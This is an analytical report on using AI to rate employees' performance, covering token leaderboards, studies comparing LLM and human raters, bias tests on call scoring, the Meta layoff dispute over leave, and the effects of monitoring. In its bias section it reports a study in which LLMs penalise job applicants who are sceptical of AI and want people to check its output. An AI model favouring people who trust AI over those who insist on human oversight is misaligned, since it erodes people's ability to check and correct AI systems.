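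There is a reasonable case for counting AI use. DORA, a research programme on software development, points out that a leaderboard is a fairly low-stakes way to get hesitant programmers to try new tools, and that a company can't benefit from tools nobody uses. The Chinese company that required 200 queries a month did get staff to try its assistant. But this argument supports a temporary count of who has started using the tools, and only while the stakes stay low. Once a manager uses the count to decide who is good at their job, people have a reason to inflate it.

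LeadDev, a publication for software managers, reports that Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and Uber have scaled back or ended their token leaderboards. In its 2026 survey, 57 per cent of respondents said the measure fails to gauge real value, and 19 per cent rated the practice as effective. Duolingo, the language-learning company, has also backtracked on a 2025 decision about AI use, according to SHRM, an American association for human resources staff. Still, an analyst in another SHRM article expects many large employers to rate "AI fluency" within a year, with some measure of usage underlying the rating.

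### Separating a person's work from the AI's

Even an employer that ignores tokens and looks only at finished work now has trouble knowing whom to credit. In a survey of 200 directors and senior managers at large companies in Singapore, reported in AsiaOne's *Performance appraisals* (2026), 63 per cent said it had become harder to gauge an employee's original contribution. Of the 87 per cent who had changed how they evaluate staff, 75 per cent rewarded frequent AI use and 63 per cent gave more weight to critical thinking. The survey's sponsor, monday.com, sells software for organising work and so has an interest in the problem.

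Suppose that two analysts hand in equally polished reports. One accepted the AI's draft, which happened to be right. The other noticed that her AI draft used last year's prices and corrected it. The employer could fairly reward both for this month's work, since both reports are good. But the difference matters for promotion, because only the second analyst has shown that she can catch an error.

Chris Jordan of monday.com recommends recording the brief, the main decisions and what the AI contributed, and then judging people on how they framed the problem or challenged the output. That would help the analyst who fixed the prices. But it would also require the employer to record much more of how people think and work, which opponents of monitoring object to. And if employees learn that challenging the AI counts in their favor, some will challenge drafts that were fine.

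### Whether managers' impressions are any better

Supporters of scoring reply that managers' impressions have the same faults. One restaurant owner told Sum and colleagues that he felt addicted to checking his security cameras. When he saw an employee standing still, he would assume laziness without knowing what had happened a minute before. A manager can also overlook an employee who quietly helps colleagues, or blame someone for a difficult customer. Employees also game managers' impressions by staying late when the boss does or praising the boss's ideas.

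Houston's old appraisals were not much use either. Cullen and colleagues report that they rated 97 per cent of teachers "proficient" or better and that the district had no recorded rating for almost a third of staff. After the district added pupils' progress to the new appraisals, the share of teachers rated ineffective rose from 0.5 to 6 per cent. The rise doesn't prove that the new appraisals were more accurate, because a measure that compares teachers with each other will always put some at the bottom. The weakest fifth of teachers, by the economists' combined measure, became more likely to leave, but the change was too small to detectably affect pupils' results.

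The supporters' strongest point is that people can inspect a score. Years of scores allowed Rothstein to show that EVAAS worked against teachers of high-scoring pupils. Nobody could have run the same test on opinions that principals never wrote down. Much of the critics' evidence comes from the scores they criticise, and it doesn't justify going back to unrecorded impressions.

But a score is easier to inspect only if the employer allows it. A Houston teacher could ask her principal to explain a bad rating and mention, for example, pupils who had arrived in March without any English, but she had no such conversation with SAS. Using both kinds of rating would help if they were independent, but the teachers alleged that the district made principals match their classroom ratings to the scores. The district denied this, and the court found enough evidence to leave the question open.

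Publishing the formula would let workers find errors, but it would also show them exactly which measures to game. This matters more for some measures than others. If workers know that a tracker counts keystrokes, they can satisfy it by holding down a key with a hairpin. But an employer loses little by publishing a rule that advisers must tell every client about a legal deadline, because the easiest way to satisfy the rule is to tell them.

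## Whether AI ratings are more accurate than human ones

Rilke and Sliwka found that an LLM's leniency and its tendency to rate people near the middle of the scale depended partly on how clear the evidence of performance was. They ran three studies with GPT-5-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller LLMs. In the first, it rated chief executives, whose performance is largely a matter of opinion. In the second, it rated job applications of known quality. In the third, it rated people doing a typing task in which every item had a right answer, and it was far more accurate than human raters.

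Most jobs fall somewhere between running a company and typing words from images. Other researchers have tested AI on such work, with mixed results.

### Chief executives and job applicants

The first study covered the chief executives of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The prompt included each executive's name, the company, the year 2024 and a five-point scale from "unsatisfactory" to "outstanding". About 60 per cent of the executives got the middle rating, and almost none got the lowest.

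Those ratings could be fair, since nobody can say exactly what "meets expectations" means for a chief executive. Rilke and Sliwka therefore tried a second scale, on which a 5 meant the best fifth of S&P 500 executives and a 1 meant the worst fifth. About 100 executives belong in the worst fifth by definition, but the model put only one there (0.2 per cent) when it rated them one at a time, and four (0.8 per cent) when it rated five in the same prompt. The average rating should have been 3.0, but it was about 3.6 when the model rated one executive at a time and slightly higher when it rated several together.

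Rilke and Sliwka suggest that the model rated generously because its training text contains few very harsh comments about leaders. That is plausible, but they did not test it. The prompt also contained no performance data, so the task resembled asking a manager to rate a stranger by reputation. An employer would normally supply more evidence, although colleagues' written feedback may also be lenient.

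For the second study, the model wrote 540 short applications for three entry-level jobs, including junior business analyst. Rilke and Sliwka specified how good each application should be, from the bottom fifth of applicants to the top fifth. A separate instance of the model then rated the applications without access to the intended quality. The table shows the average gap between its ratings and the intended quality, in points on the five-point scale.

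| Scale | One at a time | Three together | Five together |
|---|---|---|---|
| General labels, such as "meets expectations" | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Fifths of all applicants | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.53 |

Giving every application a 3 would have produced an average error of about 1.2 points, so the model could clearly tell good applications from bad ones. It was more accurate when it compared five applications at once, and comparison also makes human raters more accurate. Changing the scale made the results look much better but had little effect on accuracy. With the scale of fifths and five applications at a time, the model put about 20 per cent of them at each level. An employer that judges a system by how well it spreads people out could mistake this even spread for better judgement.

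The applications were also unusually easy to tell apart. In a sample from the bottom fifth, the applicant admits to having little work experience and to having used Excel "a bit", while the applicant in one from the top fifth mentions graduating in the top tenth of the class and lists five software tools. The same model wrote and rated the applications, so it may have recognised the kind of text it produces when asked for a weak application.

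### The typing task

The third study used data from Kusterer and Sliwka's experiment, in which each online worker typed the text from 100 hard-to-read images. The images were split into ten pages of ten, and workers had between 17 and 25 seconds for each page. A worker's true performance was the percentage of the 100 images they typed correctly.

A human rater saw the worker's result on one random page but did not know how much time the worker had for it. The rater also learned that workers typed 42.5 per cent of the images correctly on average, with a standard deviation of 15.5 percentage points. The rater then estimated the worker's performance across all ten pages on a scale from 0 to 100. GPT-5-mini received the same information and instructions.

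The model's average error was 8.9 points lower than the human raters' when the rating had no consequences, and 12.6 points lower when the rating set the worker's bonus. Human raters who knew a bonus was at stake rated the same page result 9.7 points higher, which earned the worker about 19 cents more. The model's ratings stayed the same when the prompt mentioned the bonus.

Even in this task, the model needed a well-defined scale. When Rilke and Sliwka asked for a rating from "unsatisfactory" to "outstanding", it gave 56.5 per cent of the workers the middle rating, because the prompt didn't explain how many correct images would count as exceeding expectations. When they asked which fifth of the group each worker's performance fell in, the model no longer rated too generously or clustered its ratings in the middle.

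### How much one page can show

The best estimate of a worker's true performance is not the page result itself. Someone who types 80 per cent of one page correctly probably had some luck, such as a page with a long time limit, and did less well on the others. The usual correction moves the estimate towards the average:

estimate = average + b × (page result − average),

where b is the share of the variation in page results that comes from real differences between workers. If luck played no part, b would be 1 and the rater should copy the page result. If page results were pure luck, b would be 0 and everyone should get 42.5.

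A statistician could estimate b from what the raters were told. If a worker has a 42.5 per cent chance of typing each image correctly, the worker's scores on pages of ten images will vary by chance with a standard deviation of √(0.425 × 0.575 ÷ 10), or 15.6 percentage points. The workers' true performance varies by almost the same amount, 15.5 points. Luck and ability therefore contribute about equally to the differences in scores, so b is about 0.5.

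Rilke and Sliwka found their benchmark in another way, by fitting a straight line to the workers' page results and true performance. The model's ratings follow that line closely and come to almost exactly

rating = 42.5 + 0.525 × (page result − 42.5).

A worker with 30 per cent on the page gets a rating of about 36, and one with 80 per cent gets about 62. The formula that converts these percentages into ratings accounts for 99 per cent of the variation in the model's ratings, so an employer could get nearly the same ratings from a spreadsheet without an LLM. Rilke and Sliwka compare the model's errors with people's, but not with those of a formula. Their result may therefore show the advantage of applying any sensible rule consistently, not of using LLMs in particular.

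When no bonus was at stake, people gave an average rating of about 42.7 for a page result of 42.5 per cent, which is almost perfect, but individual raters disagreed widely about identical page results. Most of the model's 8.9-point lead must therefore come from its lack of this variation. Averaging several people's ratings would probably have closed much of the gap, but it would not have removed the extra generosity when a bonus was at stake.

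The model did produce a good rule from a description in ordinary language, which has some value because an employer without a statistician might never have written the formula.

Even the best rule is wrong about some individuals. Someone who types 80 per cent correctly on every page would get 62, 18 points too low, and only checking more pages could fix that. An employer that has checked all ten pages can count the correct answers and no longer needs a rater. So the study's strongest result comes from a kind of work where AI judgement is useful mainly when checking everything would be too expensive.

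The human raters were also online workers paid to act as supervisors. Real managers might have been more lenient, since they have to face the employee afterwards, or more accurate, since they would have seen more than one page. The study can't show whether the model treats groups of workers equally either, because the page result was the only information about the worker in the prompt.

### Written work and conversations

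A report or a customer call has no answer key, so researchers usually compare AI ratings of such work with experts' ratings. Li, Zhou and Xu did this with GPT-4 in *From Text to Insight* (2024). The 2026 version, published in *Personnel Psychology*, added GPT-5, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek v3. For 744 pieces of written work, it compares the ratings of the models and of ordinary human evaluators with the consensus of outside experts.

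The highest correlation between a model's ratings and the experts' was 0.62, compared with 0.50 for the pooled ratings of the human evaluators. The models were also more consistent than people. GPT-4 was prone to the halo effect, in which one strong impression influences the rest of a judgement, but the newer models were barely affected.

This is better evidence about office work than the typing task is. The models had to read and judge the work, which no simple formula could have done, and the best of them did better than several people's combined ratings. But 0.62 is the highest figure among several models, so an employer that buys just one may get less accurate ratings. Even that figure leaves most of the variation in the experts' ratings unexplained.

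*Scalable AI-based clinical communication training and automated assessment* (2026) reports a stronger result for conversations. GPT-5.4's ratings of clinical communication had a correlation of 0.76 with the average human rating, which put it in the upper range of the individual human raters. This figure is probably slightly too high, because the researchers chose GPT-5.4 for its performance on these same ratings. The best correlation any model achieved was 0.80 for empowering the patient, 0.70 for empathy and 0.60 for being explicit.

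### Teaching

A transcript leaves out much more of what matters in a classroom than of what matters in a written report. *I Code or AI Code* (Fong, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5 with trained human raters on 71 recordings from Hong Kong kindergartens. Two people watched each video and rated ten aspects of the teaching from 1 to 7. GPT-5 received a transcript, the rating manual and 16 practice transcripts with the human scores. Its correlation with the human raters was 0.41 for emotional support, 0.20 for instructional support and 0.12 for classroom organisation. The last two correlations could be due to chance.

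Fong and colleagues also report a weighted kappa of 0.68, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, which is acceptable by the rating system's standards. The contrast probably arises because kappa combined all ten aspects. Both the people and the model gave nearly every teacher high marks for avoiding hostility and low marks for developing children's understanding of concepts. A rater can therefore score well on this measure by learning the typical mark for each aspect, without being able to tell better teachers from worse ones, as an appraisal must.

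The researchers made the model's task easier by selecting recordings with clear speech and preferring classrooms with one teacher, which excluded 83 per cent of the videos. But the model worked from transcripts, which don't show a teacher's smile or a child wandering off. A model that can interpret the video might do much better. For now, Fong and colleagues recommend AI ratings for preliminary screening and for helping teachers reflect on their work, not for high-stakes evaluation.

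Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, had 16 LLMs rate transcripts of maths lessons in American primary schools. They compared these ratings with those of experts and with value-added estimates of pupils' progress, the kind of measure that Houston used. The models agreed with each other much more than with the experts. The models closest to the experts were no better at identifying the classes that learned more, and were often worse.

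Employers may not be able to solve this by using three models and trusting a rating when all three agree. When Hardy and Kim tried that, it often made the ratings a worse guide to pupils' progress, probably because the models made the same mistakes about what good teaching looks like in writing.

Value-added estimates are noisy, and part of one lesson is weak evidence of the quality of a year's teaching, so even an excellent rater's scores would be only weakly linked to pupils' progress. Noise in the estimates can't explain why the models agreed with each other more than with the experts, but part of the reason may be that all the models read transcripts while the experts watched videos.

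### When the same work gets a different score

An AI model may rate the same work consistently and still be much harsher than another model. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models mark 2,377 student essays in Portuguese and English, with each model marking nearly every essay at least three times. Averaging two marks from the same model was enough to make its result highly repeatable. But on the 1,000-point scale of a Brazilian university entrance exam, the harshest model's marks were 219 points lower than the most generous model's.

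All the models ranked the essays about equally well, with correlations of 0.47 to 0.56 with the human marks. Correlation doesn't show how harshly a model marks, because subtracting 200 points from every mark leaves it unchanged. Harshness matters a great deal if an employer dismisses everyone below a fixed score, though little if the employer only wants to know who is best.

Model updates caused the same problem. The average mark shifted in all five comparisons of an older model with a newer one from the same company, by as much as 133 points, or about 13 points on a 100-point scale. After a shift that large, an adviser whose calls scored 88 in June could score 75 in July for identical work. To an employer who didn't know about the update, it would look as if the whole team had got worse at once.

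Sunkavalli also tested correcting the model's scale to match human marks on 30 to 100 essays. In the worst case, this reduced the share of wrongful fails from 56 to 10 per cent. Re-marking the same 20 essays after each update detected four of the five shifts. An employer could do the same with old calls or reports.

Neither method corrects a model's misjudgement of a particular essay. Asking the model to mark the essay again doesn't help much either, because the average of several marks is more stable but not more accurate. On three of the four sets of English essays, a second trained person came closer to the first person's mark than the models did.

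### A test on real staff

*Comparative Study of Artificial Intelligence Accuracy on Project Team Member Assessment* (Hutajulu, Simanjuntak and colleagues, 2026) tested AI ratings of 32 staff at an Indonesian training organisation who ran courses for representatives of 619 educational institutions. Five LLMs rated the staff from profiles based on interviews. The researchers compared these ratings, and those of the organisation's human resources (HR) department, with the share of course participants who graduated.

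All five models gave higher ratings than HR did. Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratings correlated with graduation rates at 0.70 and GLM 4.7's at 0.67, while ChatGPT 5.2's had no meaningful relationship with them. HR's ratings correlated at −0.49, so the staff it rated higher tended to have lower graduation rates.

This is weak evidence that two of the models rate staff much more accurately than HR does. With only 32 people, a correlation of 0.70 is compatible with a true value from about 0.46 to 0.84. Hutajulu and colleagues argue that small samples tend to hide real effects, not to produce false ones. That is partly true, but the effects that do stand out in a small sample are often exaggerated. The profiles also included staff members' "project achievements", so the models may have had evidence of the results they were supposed to predict. And if the organisation sent its best trainers to the most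 difficult groups, HR's ratings could have been correct and still produced a negative correlation.

In the study, DeepSeek V3.2's ratings came closest to HR's but predicted graduation less well than Claude's or GLM's, so an employer shouldn't choose a model simply because its ratings match those of managers.

### Which jobs the claim covers

The claim that AI is more accurate is strongest for jobs made up of many similar items, each either right or wrong, when the employer can check only some of them. Data entry is the clearest example, and checking whether claims handlers applied a fixed rule may be another. Once someone has marked a sample of the work, a simple formula might rate these jobs just as accurately as AI.

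There is also reasonable evidence for AI ratings of self-contained written work, and of recorded conversations when the rater has clear criteria. A company could expect a good LLM to rate a set of market reports at least as well as a typical colleague. It should be more careful with the rating of a single call, since the strongest models in the Dialpad test got 12 to 14 per cent of the checklist answers wrong.

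The claim does not yet hold for teaching, and there is little reason to assume it holds for nursing or managing a shop, where much of the work is never recorded in a transcript. IZA@LISER's *AI as the evaluator* (2026), a summary from the research network that published Rilke and Sliwka's paper, reaches a similar conclusion about subjective evaluation in general. No study in this report compares an LLM's ratings with experienced managers' ratings of the same employees, based on a full year's evidence, and then checks both against later performance.

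Many jobs include some tasks that an LLM can judge better and others that a manager can. An LLM may be better at judging whether an insurance adviser's letters explain the policy correctly, while her manager is better at judging how she calms an angry client in the office or trains a new colleague. If her employer asks the LLM for a single rating of her performance, its accuracy on the letters doesn't justify relying on its guess about the rest of her work.

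## Whether AI ratings treat groups of workers equally

An AI system can be more accurate than managers overall and still rate some groups of workers too low. It may score the same work differently depending on who did it, for example by giving a call a lower score when the agent is named Imran than when he is named Daniel. It may also count something that one group has less opportunity to produce. A yearly total of closed cases favours people who were at work all year, so it tends to disadvantage women, who take more leave for births and care, even if the software has no data on anyone's sex.

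An employer can check whether identity affects a rating by running a counterfactual test, which means changing one irrelevant detail, such as a name, and seeing whether the rating changes. But this test would miss the problem with the yearly total, because a record with three empty months gets the same low score whatever name is on it.

### Changing one detail and scoring the call again

Mayilvaghanan and colleagues ran counterfactual tests on automated call scoring. They gave 18 LLMs the transcripts of 3,000 real calls, averaging about 20 minutes, and had the models answer 30 yes/no questions about the agents. Ten were fairly factual, such as whether the agent resolved the problem, and 20 were more subjective, such as whether the agent listened actively.

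The researchers then changed 13 details, one at a time. In some tests they edited the agent's words, for example by replacing the name John with Sathya or making a request more polite. In others they added a phrase that suggests a religion or ethnic group, or a remark about using a screen reader. They also put notes above the transcript. These described the agent's past scores, job title or earlier coaching, the customer, or something irrelevant, such as the weather.

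Their main measure is the flip rate, the share of comparisons in which the answer changed:

flip rate = D ÷ (N × P),

where N is the number of calls, P is the number of pairs of versions of each call, and D is the number of pairs with different answers. The gender test has two versions of each call, a man's and a woman's, so P is 1. The ethnicity test has six versions, which make 15 pairs.

Across all the changes, the average flip rate ranged from 5.4 per cent for Claude 4 Sonnet to 13.0 per cent for Llama 3.2 3B, a much smaller model. The table shows the average across all 18 models for some of the changes.

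| What changed | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| Coaching notes from earlier calls | 16.4% |
| Agent's ethnicity, shown by name and phrases | 9.7% |
| Customer's status, such as VIP or standard | 9.6% |
| Agent's religion, shown by name and phrases | 9.2% |
| Agent's past scores | 9.0% |
| How directly the agent spoke | 7.6% |
| Agent's gender | 6.8% |
| Agent's religion, shown by name only | 6.3% |
| Agent's ethnicity, shown by name only | 6.0% |

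The flip rates for names are lower than the share of calls the names affected, because they count pairs of versions. If the six versions of a call don't all get the same answer, between 5 and 9 of the 15 pairs will differ. A flip rate of 6.0 per cent therefore means that between 10 and 18 per cent of calls got a "yes" under some names and a "no" under others.

Earlier coaching notes had the largest effect. They also changed the model's score for how much the agent needed to improve by an average of 25.6 points out of 100. An old bias can therefore carry over into new ratings. If a manager unfairly wrote last year that a woman "needs more empathy", a model that reads the note may find the same fault in calls where a man would have passed. An employer can easily prevent this by not showing the model earlier notes.

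Choosing an accurate model doesn't solve the problem. Four of the models answered 79 to 83 per cent of the questions correctly, but their flip rates ranged from 6.3 to 10.9 per cent.

### What a flip rate leaves open

Some LLMs give different answers when run twice on the same call, so some answers would flip even without a name change. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues checked for this by running the unchanged calls several times.

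| Model | Flip rate after a change | Flip rate on identical calls |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 5.4% | 1.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 10.6% | 0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 10.9% | 9.0% |

Most of DeepSeek R1's flips could be random. Claude 3.5 Haiku always repeated its answer on an unchanged call, so all of its flips were responses to the changes. The researchers conclude that the models in general respond systematically and unfairly to the changed details.

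The first half of that conclusion is well supported, but the second half needs more evidence. A model's answers could change after any edit to the text, including edits unrelated to identity. The researchers' tests on 1,200 invented calls suggest that this explains much of the effect. In those tests, notes about matters such as the weather, the phone system or queue length changed 6.9 per cent of answers, compared with 6.4 per cent for gender, 5.7 per cent for ethnic names and 5.4 per cent for religious names. A better comparison would replace one name with another from the same group, such as John with Peter. If that changed as many answers as replacing John with Sathya, the model would be unreliable but not necessarily biased against Indian agents.

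A flip rate also counts changes in either direction, so it can't show which group is rated lower. Suppose a model marks 1,000 calls twice, once with a man's name and once with a woman's, and 68 answers change. If 34 changes favour the men and 34 favour the women, both groups have the same pass rate. If 60 favour the men and 8 favour the women, the women's pass rate is 5.2 percentage points lower. The flip rate is 6.8 per cent in both cases. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues report how often the answers flipped but not which way, so their results don't show that the models favoured men over women or one ethnic group over another.

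Flips that cancel out across a group can still harm individuals. An employee who loses a bonus because her name changed the model's rating isn't helped when a similar error lets a colleague pass. But these flips are closer to rater noise than to group bias, so an employer could reduce their effect by averaging ratings over many calls.

Some of the edits also changed more than the agent's apparent identity. In one published example, an agent edited to seem White greets the customer with "howdy folks, how's it going?" and says scams like the customer's are "a dime a dozen". A fair supervisor might mark her down for that. In another, an agent with a disability asks the customer for extra time, which could matter to a question about efficiency. The researchers used an LLM to reject edits that altered the meaning of a call, and it rejected 16 per cent of those that added ethnic phrases and 20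 per cent of those that added religious ones. Human checkers approved about 98 per cent of the rest. Still, the tests that changed only a name isolate identity better, and they had the lowest flip rates in the table.

The study probably understates the problem in one respect. The speech recognition software got about one word in nine wrong, and changing a name in the finished transcript can't show whether the software made more mistakes with some accents than with others.

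The researchers work for Observe.AI, which sells call-scoring software. That doesn't obviously undermine the findings, since the company has more reason to play down such problems than to exaggerate them. But outsiders can't repeat the main test because the real calls are confidential.

### Telling the model to be fair

Mayilvaghanan and colleagues also instructed eight of the models to be fair, to treat every transcript as anonymous, and to ignore the agent's identity, past performance and style of speech. The flip rate fell by 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points for seven models and rose by 0.3 points for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

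This is a modest but useful improvement from a change that takes almost no effort. Claude 4 Sonnet's flip rate fell by 2.5 points, nearly half of its original rate. However, the same instructions also included a strict rule to answer "no" when evidence was missing. That rule could reduce flips by itself, since a doubtful case would get a "no" under every name. Some of the gain may therefore have come from harsher marking of borderline calls rather than fairer treatment of the people who made them.

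Removing the agent's name from the transcript before the model reads it would be more reliable than asking the model to ignore the name. An employer can automate this, but the agent's phrases would remain.

An employer also cannot rely on buying the model that did best in the study. Claude 4 Sonnet had the lowest flip rate on the real calls, but its average on the invented calls was about 9.8 per cent, worse than six of the seven other models. The invented calls were much shorter and may have contained different kinds of borderline cases. A bank that wants to know how a model treats its agents needs to run the test on the bank's own calls and repeat it when the vendor changes the model.

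### Which groups LLMs favour

Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BiasLab*, measured the direction of ten LLMs' preferences by asking whether they agreed with claims about six workplace topics, such as whether men or women make better leaders. The researchers collected 43,200 responses in 12 languages. All ten models favoured female managers over male ones and older workers over younger ones. They also favoured the view that candidates with employment gaps are equally capable.

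These results show that LLMs don't always repeat old prejudices against women and older people. Developers may have trained the models to avoid such prejudices and overcorrected. But the preferences could be milder than they sound because of how the researchers calculated them.

They presented each claim in two mirrored versions. In a simplified example, one version says that men are better managers than women and the other says the reverse. A model scores +2 for strongly agreeing, +1 for agreeing, 0 for a neutral answer, −1 for disagreeing and −2 for strongly disagreeing. The researchers reversed the sign for one version and took the average:

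preference for men = (score for "men are better" − score for "women are better") ÷ 2.

A model that disagrees with both claims scores (−1 + 1) ÷ 2 = 0, which means no preference. A model that disagrees that men are better but gives a neutral answer about women scores (−1 − 0) ÷ 2 = −0.5, which counts as a preference for women even though the model never agreed that women are better. Guey and colleagues repeatedly found that models rejected the claims they disfavoured more strongly than they endorsed the opposite ones.

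The models also judged general statements rather than individual people. A manager who says that women make excellent leaders may still give the women on her team lower ratings, and an LLM's answers might likewise fail to predict its ratings. Finding out whether the preference affects appraisals would require giving the models identical work records for men and women and comparing the scores.

Mao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance*, ran a test of this kind with job applicants, but varied the applicants' attitude to AI instead of their sex or age. They rewrote the personal statement on each of 566 real CVs in four ways and kept the qualifications the same. One version expressed strong trust in AI, one was neutral about it, one didn't mention it, and one was sceptical but not hostile, emphasising checking AI's output and leaving decisions to people.

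Seven LLMs compared the versions in pairs. For each pair, the researchers calculated

preference = (wins − losses) ÷ number of comparisons.

This number, unlike a flip rate, shows which applicant the models favour. All seven models preferred the applicant who didn't mention AI to the sceptical one. The preference ranged from 6 per cent for Claude 3 Haiku to 62 per cent for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Without ties, 62 per cent would mean the sceptical applicant lost about 81 of every 100 comparisons. The models often explained their choices by calling the other applicant more "efficient" or "strategic".

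When Mao and colleagues compared different people's CVs, qualifications still mattered, which limited the effect. The penalty might also be smaller in an appraisal, since a year of work gives more to judge than an applicant's statement, but it could easily arise there. For example, an analyst might write in her self-assessment that she never sends out an AI draft without checking the figures. Her employer should value that habit, particularly if she has caught errors, but a model like these might mark her down for it.

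Scepticism about AI is not a characteristic like sex or religion, so penalising it creates group bias only if some groups are more sceptical than others. The researchers did not test whether they are. If older staff at a firm were more sceptical, for example, a model could give them lower ratings because of what they wrote, even if it favoured older workers when asked about age directly.

### Scores that some workers can't earn

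A system can also disadvantage a group without reacting to anyone's identity, attitude or way of speaking. Imagine a firm with 1,000 women and 1,000 men who do equally good work. During the year, 80 of the women and 40 of the men take several months of leave. The firm then lays off the 200 people with the lowest scores. If it ranks staff by their total output for the year, those 200 may include all 120 people who took leave. The other 80 would come from the remaining women and men in proportion to their numbers.

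| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Took leave | 80 | 40 |
| Laid off, ranking by yearly total | 119 | 81 |
| Laid off, ranking by output per day worked | 100 | 100 |

Women are almost one and a half times as likely as men to lose their jobs under the yearly total. Men who took leave fare just as badly as women who did, but fewer men took it. The legal concept of disparate impact covers this situation, in which a neutral-looking rule burdens a protected group more than others.

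Twenty-six Meta employees made a complaint of this kind in July 2026. They were among the roughly 8,000 people, a tenth of its workforce, whom Meta had chosen to lay off. According to Ortutay and Olson, all 26 had taken protected leave and had requested or received an adjustment for a disability. Eight were women who had taken leave for pregnancy or childbirth, four were men who had taken parental leave, and one was a woman who had cared for a relative. Their lawyers argue that a process that records such absences as reduced performance "falls more heavily on women than on men".

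In *Judge won't block Meta layoffs over AI discrimination claims*, Sellers (2026) describes the systems that the employees say Meta used, including its internal AI assistant, AI agents trained on employees' own messages and documents, dashboards of token use, and AI tools for writing performance reviews. The employees also allege that Meta calculated productivity scores from keystrokes, mouse movements, browser history and messages. They say that Meta didn't pause these systems when people were on leave, so those people's scores for productivity and AI use fell while they were away.

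Meta denies that AI chose anyone. Linh Doan, one of its human resources directors, told the court that business leaders made the selections based on job level, past performance ratings, length of service, location, job function, specialised skills and the efficiency of reporting lines. She also said that Meta selected none of the 26 because of leave or disability.

Both accounts could be partly true, because one of Doan's criteria is past performance ratings. If Meta based those ratings partly on activity scores that fell during leave, a leader who had never seen the scores could still have chosen people because they had been away. If the ratings covered only the time people worked, this criterion would not have penalised leave. How Meta produced the ratings therefore matters at least as much to the dispute as who made the final choice.

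It may also depend on where the keystroke data came from. When Meta began recording employees' keystrokes in April 2026 to train AI agents, it promised not to use the recordings to assess performance. Meta broke that promise if the employees are right about the productivity scores and the scores used those recordings.

### What the court decided

An arbitrator will decide in private whether Meta discriminated. The employees asked the federal court in Oakland, California, only to keep them in their jobs until then. Judge William Orrick refused within a week of the filing. He found that the case raised "serious questions going to the merits", but he did not find that the employees were likely to win. The two sides' sworn statements conflicted sharply, and the employees had not yet had a chance to check Meta's account against its internal records.

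To get an emergency order, the employees also had to show harm that money could not repair later. Orrick held that lost pay, health cover, leave and company shares did not qualify, because an arbitrator could award compensation for all of these. This part of the ruling concerns the timing of a remedy, not whether Meta's scores were fair. Orrick said he might reconsider if more evidence emerged.

Orrick was less certain about four employees on Meta-sponsored work visas. Once they lost their jobs, they would have at most 60 days to find another sponsor, change their immigration status or leave the country, and they could not work in the meantime. He called this harm "more than speculation" and ordered Meta to provide more information. *Meta layoffs put four employees on visa at risk of leaving US* (Chowdhury, 2026) reported on 21 July that Orrick was still seeking an explanation. The first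 of the 26 were due to leave the company the next day.

The main dispute is in private arbitration, so the public may never see the best evidence. In *Meta Layoff Suit Serves As Early Test Of AI Bias Claims*, the lawyer Manny Starr still treats the case as a guide to what evidence other workers should preserve. For someone returning from leave, the obvious records to keep are the dates of the leave and the ratings from before and after it.

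### How to test for a penalty on leave

The 26 cases alone can't show that Meta laid off a disproportionate number of people who took leave. If one employee in 20 had taken leave, a layoff of 8,000 people that ignored leave would still have included about 400 people who had taken it. Showing a disproportion requires comparing the layoff rates of the two groups. If Meta laid off 10 per cent of the people who had stayed at work and 20 per cent of those who had taken leave, it would need to explain the difference.

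Even that difference wouldn't prove that the scores caused it. For instance, people who took leave might have been more likely to work in departments that Meta was closing. Comparing people in the same department and job would help, but a version of the counterfactual test would be more direct. An employer could take the records of people who had worked all year, delete three months from each as if the person had been on leave, and recalculate the scores. Their work in the other nine months would be unchanged, so a consistent fall in scores would show that the system penalises leave.

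The test needs to cover the whole process, including any review that an LLM writes, because the review can penalise a worker for empty months even if the formula correctly skips them. All ten models that Guey and colleagues tested took the fair-minded view of people with employment gaps, but that does not protect a worker if nobody tells the LLM about the leave.

The results would also be easier to interpret than a gap between men's and women's average scores, which could reflect differences in the work. An employer could do the same for a phased return by halving a person's cases on certain days and recording the agreed reduction. If the score fell anyway, the system would not be adjusting for the agreement.

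### Whether managers treat groups more equally

None of these results shows that AI is more biased than managers. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues had people answer the questions about the original calls only to check the models' accuracy, and did not have supervisors mark the versions with changed names. Guey and colleagues tested only LLMs, as did Mao and colleagues. Imran's name might affect a supervisor's marks more than it affected those of the worst of the 18 models, or it might not affect them at all.

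The research on managers' ratings can't fill this gap, because its results can't be compared with a flip rate to tell whether managers or AI are fairer. It found an average difference between women and men of about 0.04 standard deviations, but those were real people who may have done different work. A flip rate compares the ratings of two versions of the same work, and it doesn't show which version was rated higher.

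To compare the software with managers directly, a study would give both the same calls, with the same changes of name, and report which group lost marks from each. Testing the software is easy, because it can mark a call under both names without the first marking affecting the second. A manager would recognise the call, so different managers would have to mark each version, and their ordinary disagreements would hide a small bias. If about 80 per cent of answers are "yes", reliably detecting a gap of two percentage points between men and women would take roughly 6,300 managers' answers for each version.

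Few employers could afford that for a single question. This supports the argument that software is easier to check for bias than managers are, but an employer benefits only if it runs the check and acts on the result. The employer can also hide names from software, which it can't do with a manager who works with Imran every day.

Managers have a corresponding advantage with leave because they usually know when someone was away to have a baby. They can judge her on the months she worked without needing two databases to be connected, though not all managers will. One of the 26 Meta employees alleges that his manager discouraged him from taking approved medical leave by warning that it would put him on the layoff list.

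## Whether monitoring improves work and what it costs workers

Studies since the 1980s have found that, on average, monitoring employees brings no clear gain in performance and a small rise in stress. These studies mostly looked at monitoring through call recordings, cameras and activity counts, not AI. The effect on performance varies so much between jobs, and between ways of managing people, that the average is a poor guide for any one employer.

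### The average effects

*A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2023) pooled 94 samples with 23,461 people. It found no evidence that electronic monitoring improves performance. Monitored workers were more stressed whatever the type of monitoring, but their attitudes were better where monitoring was open and less invasive.

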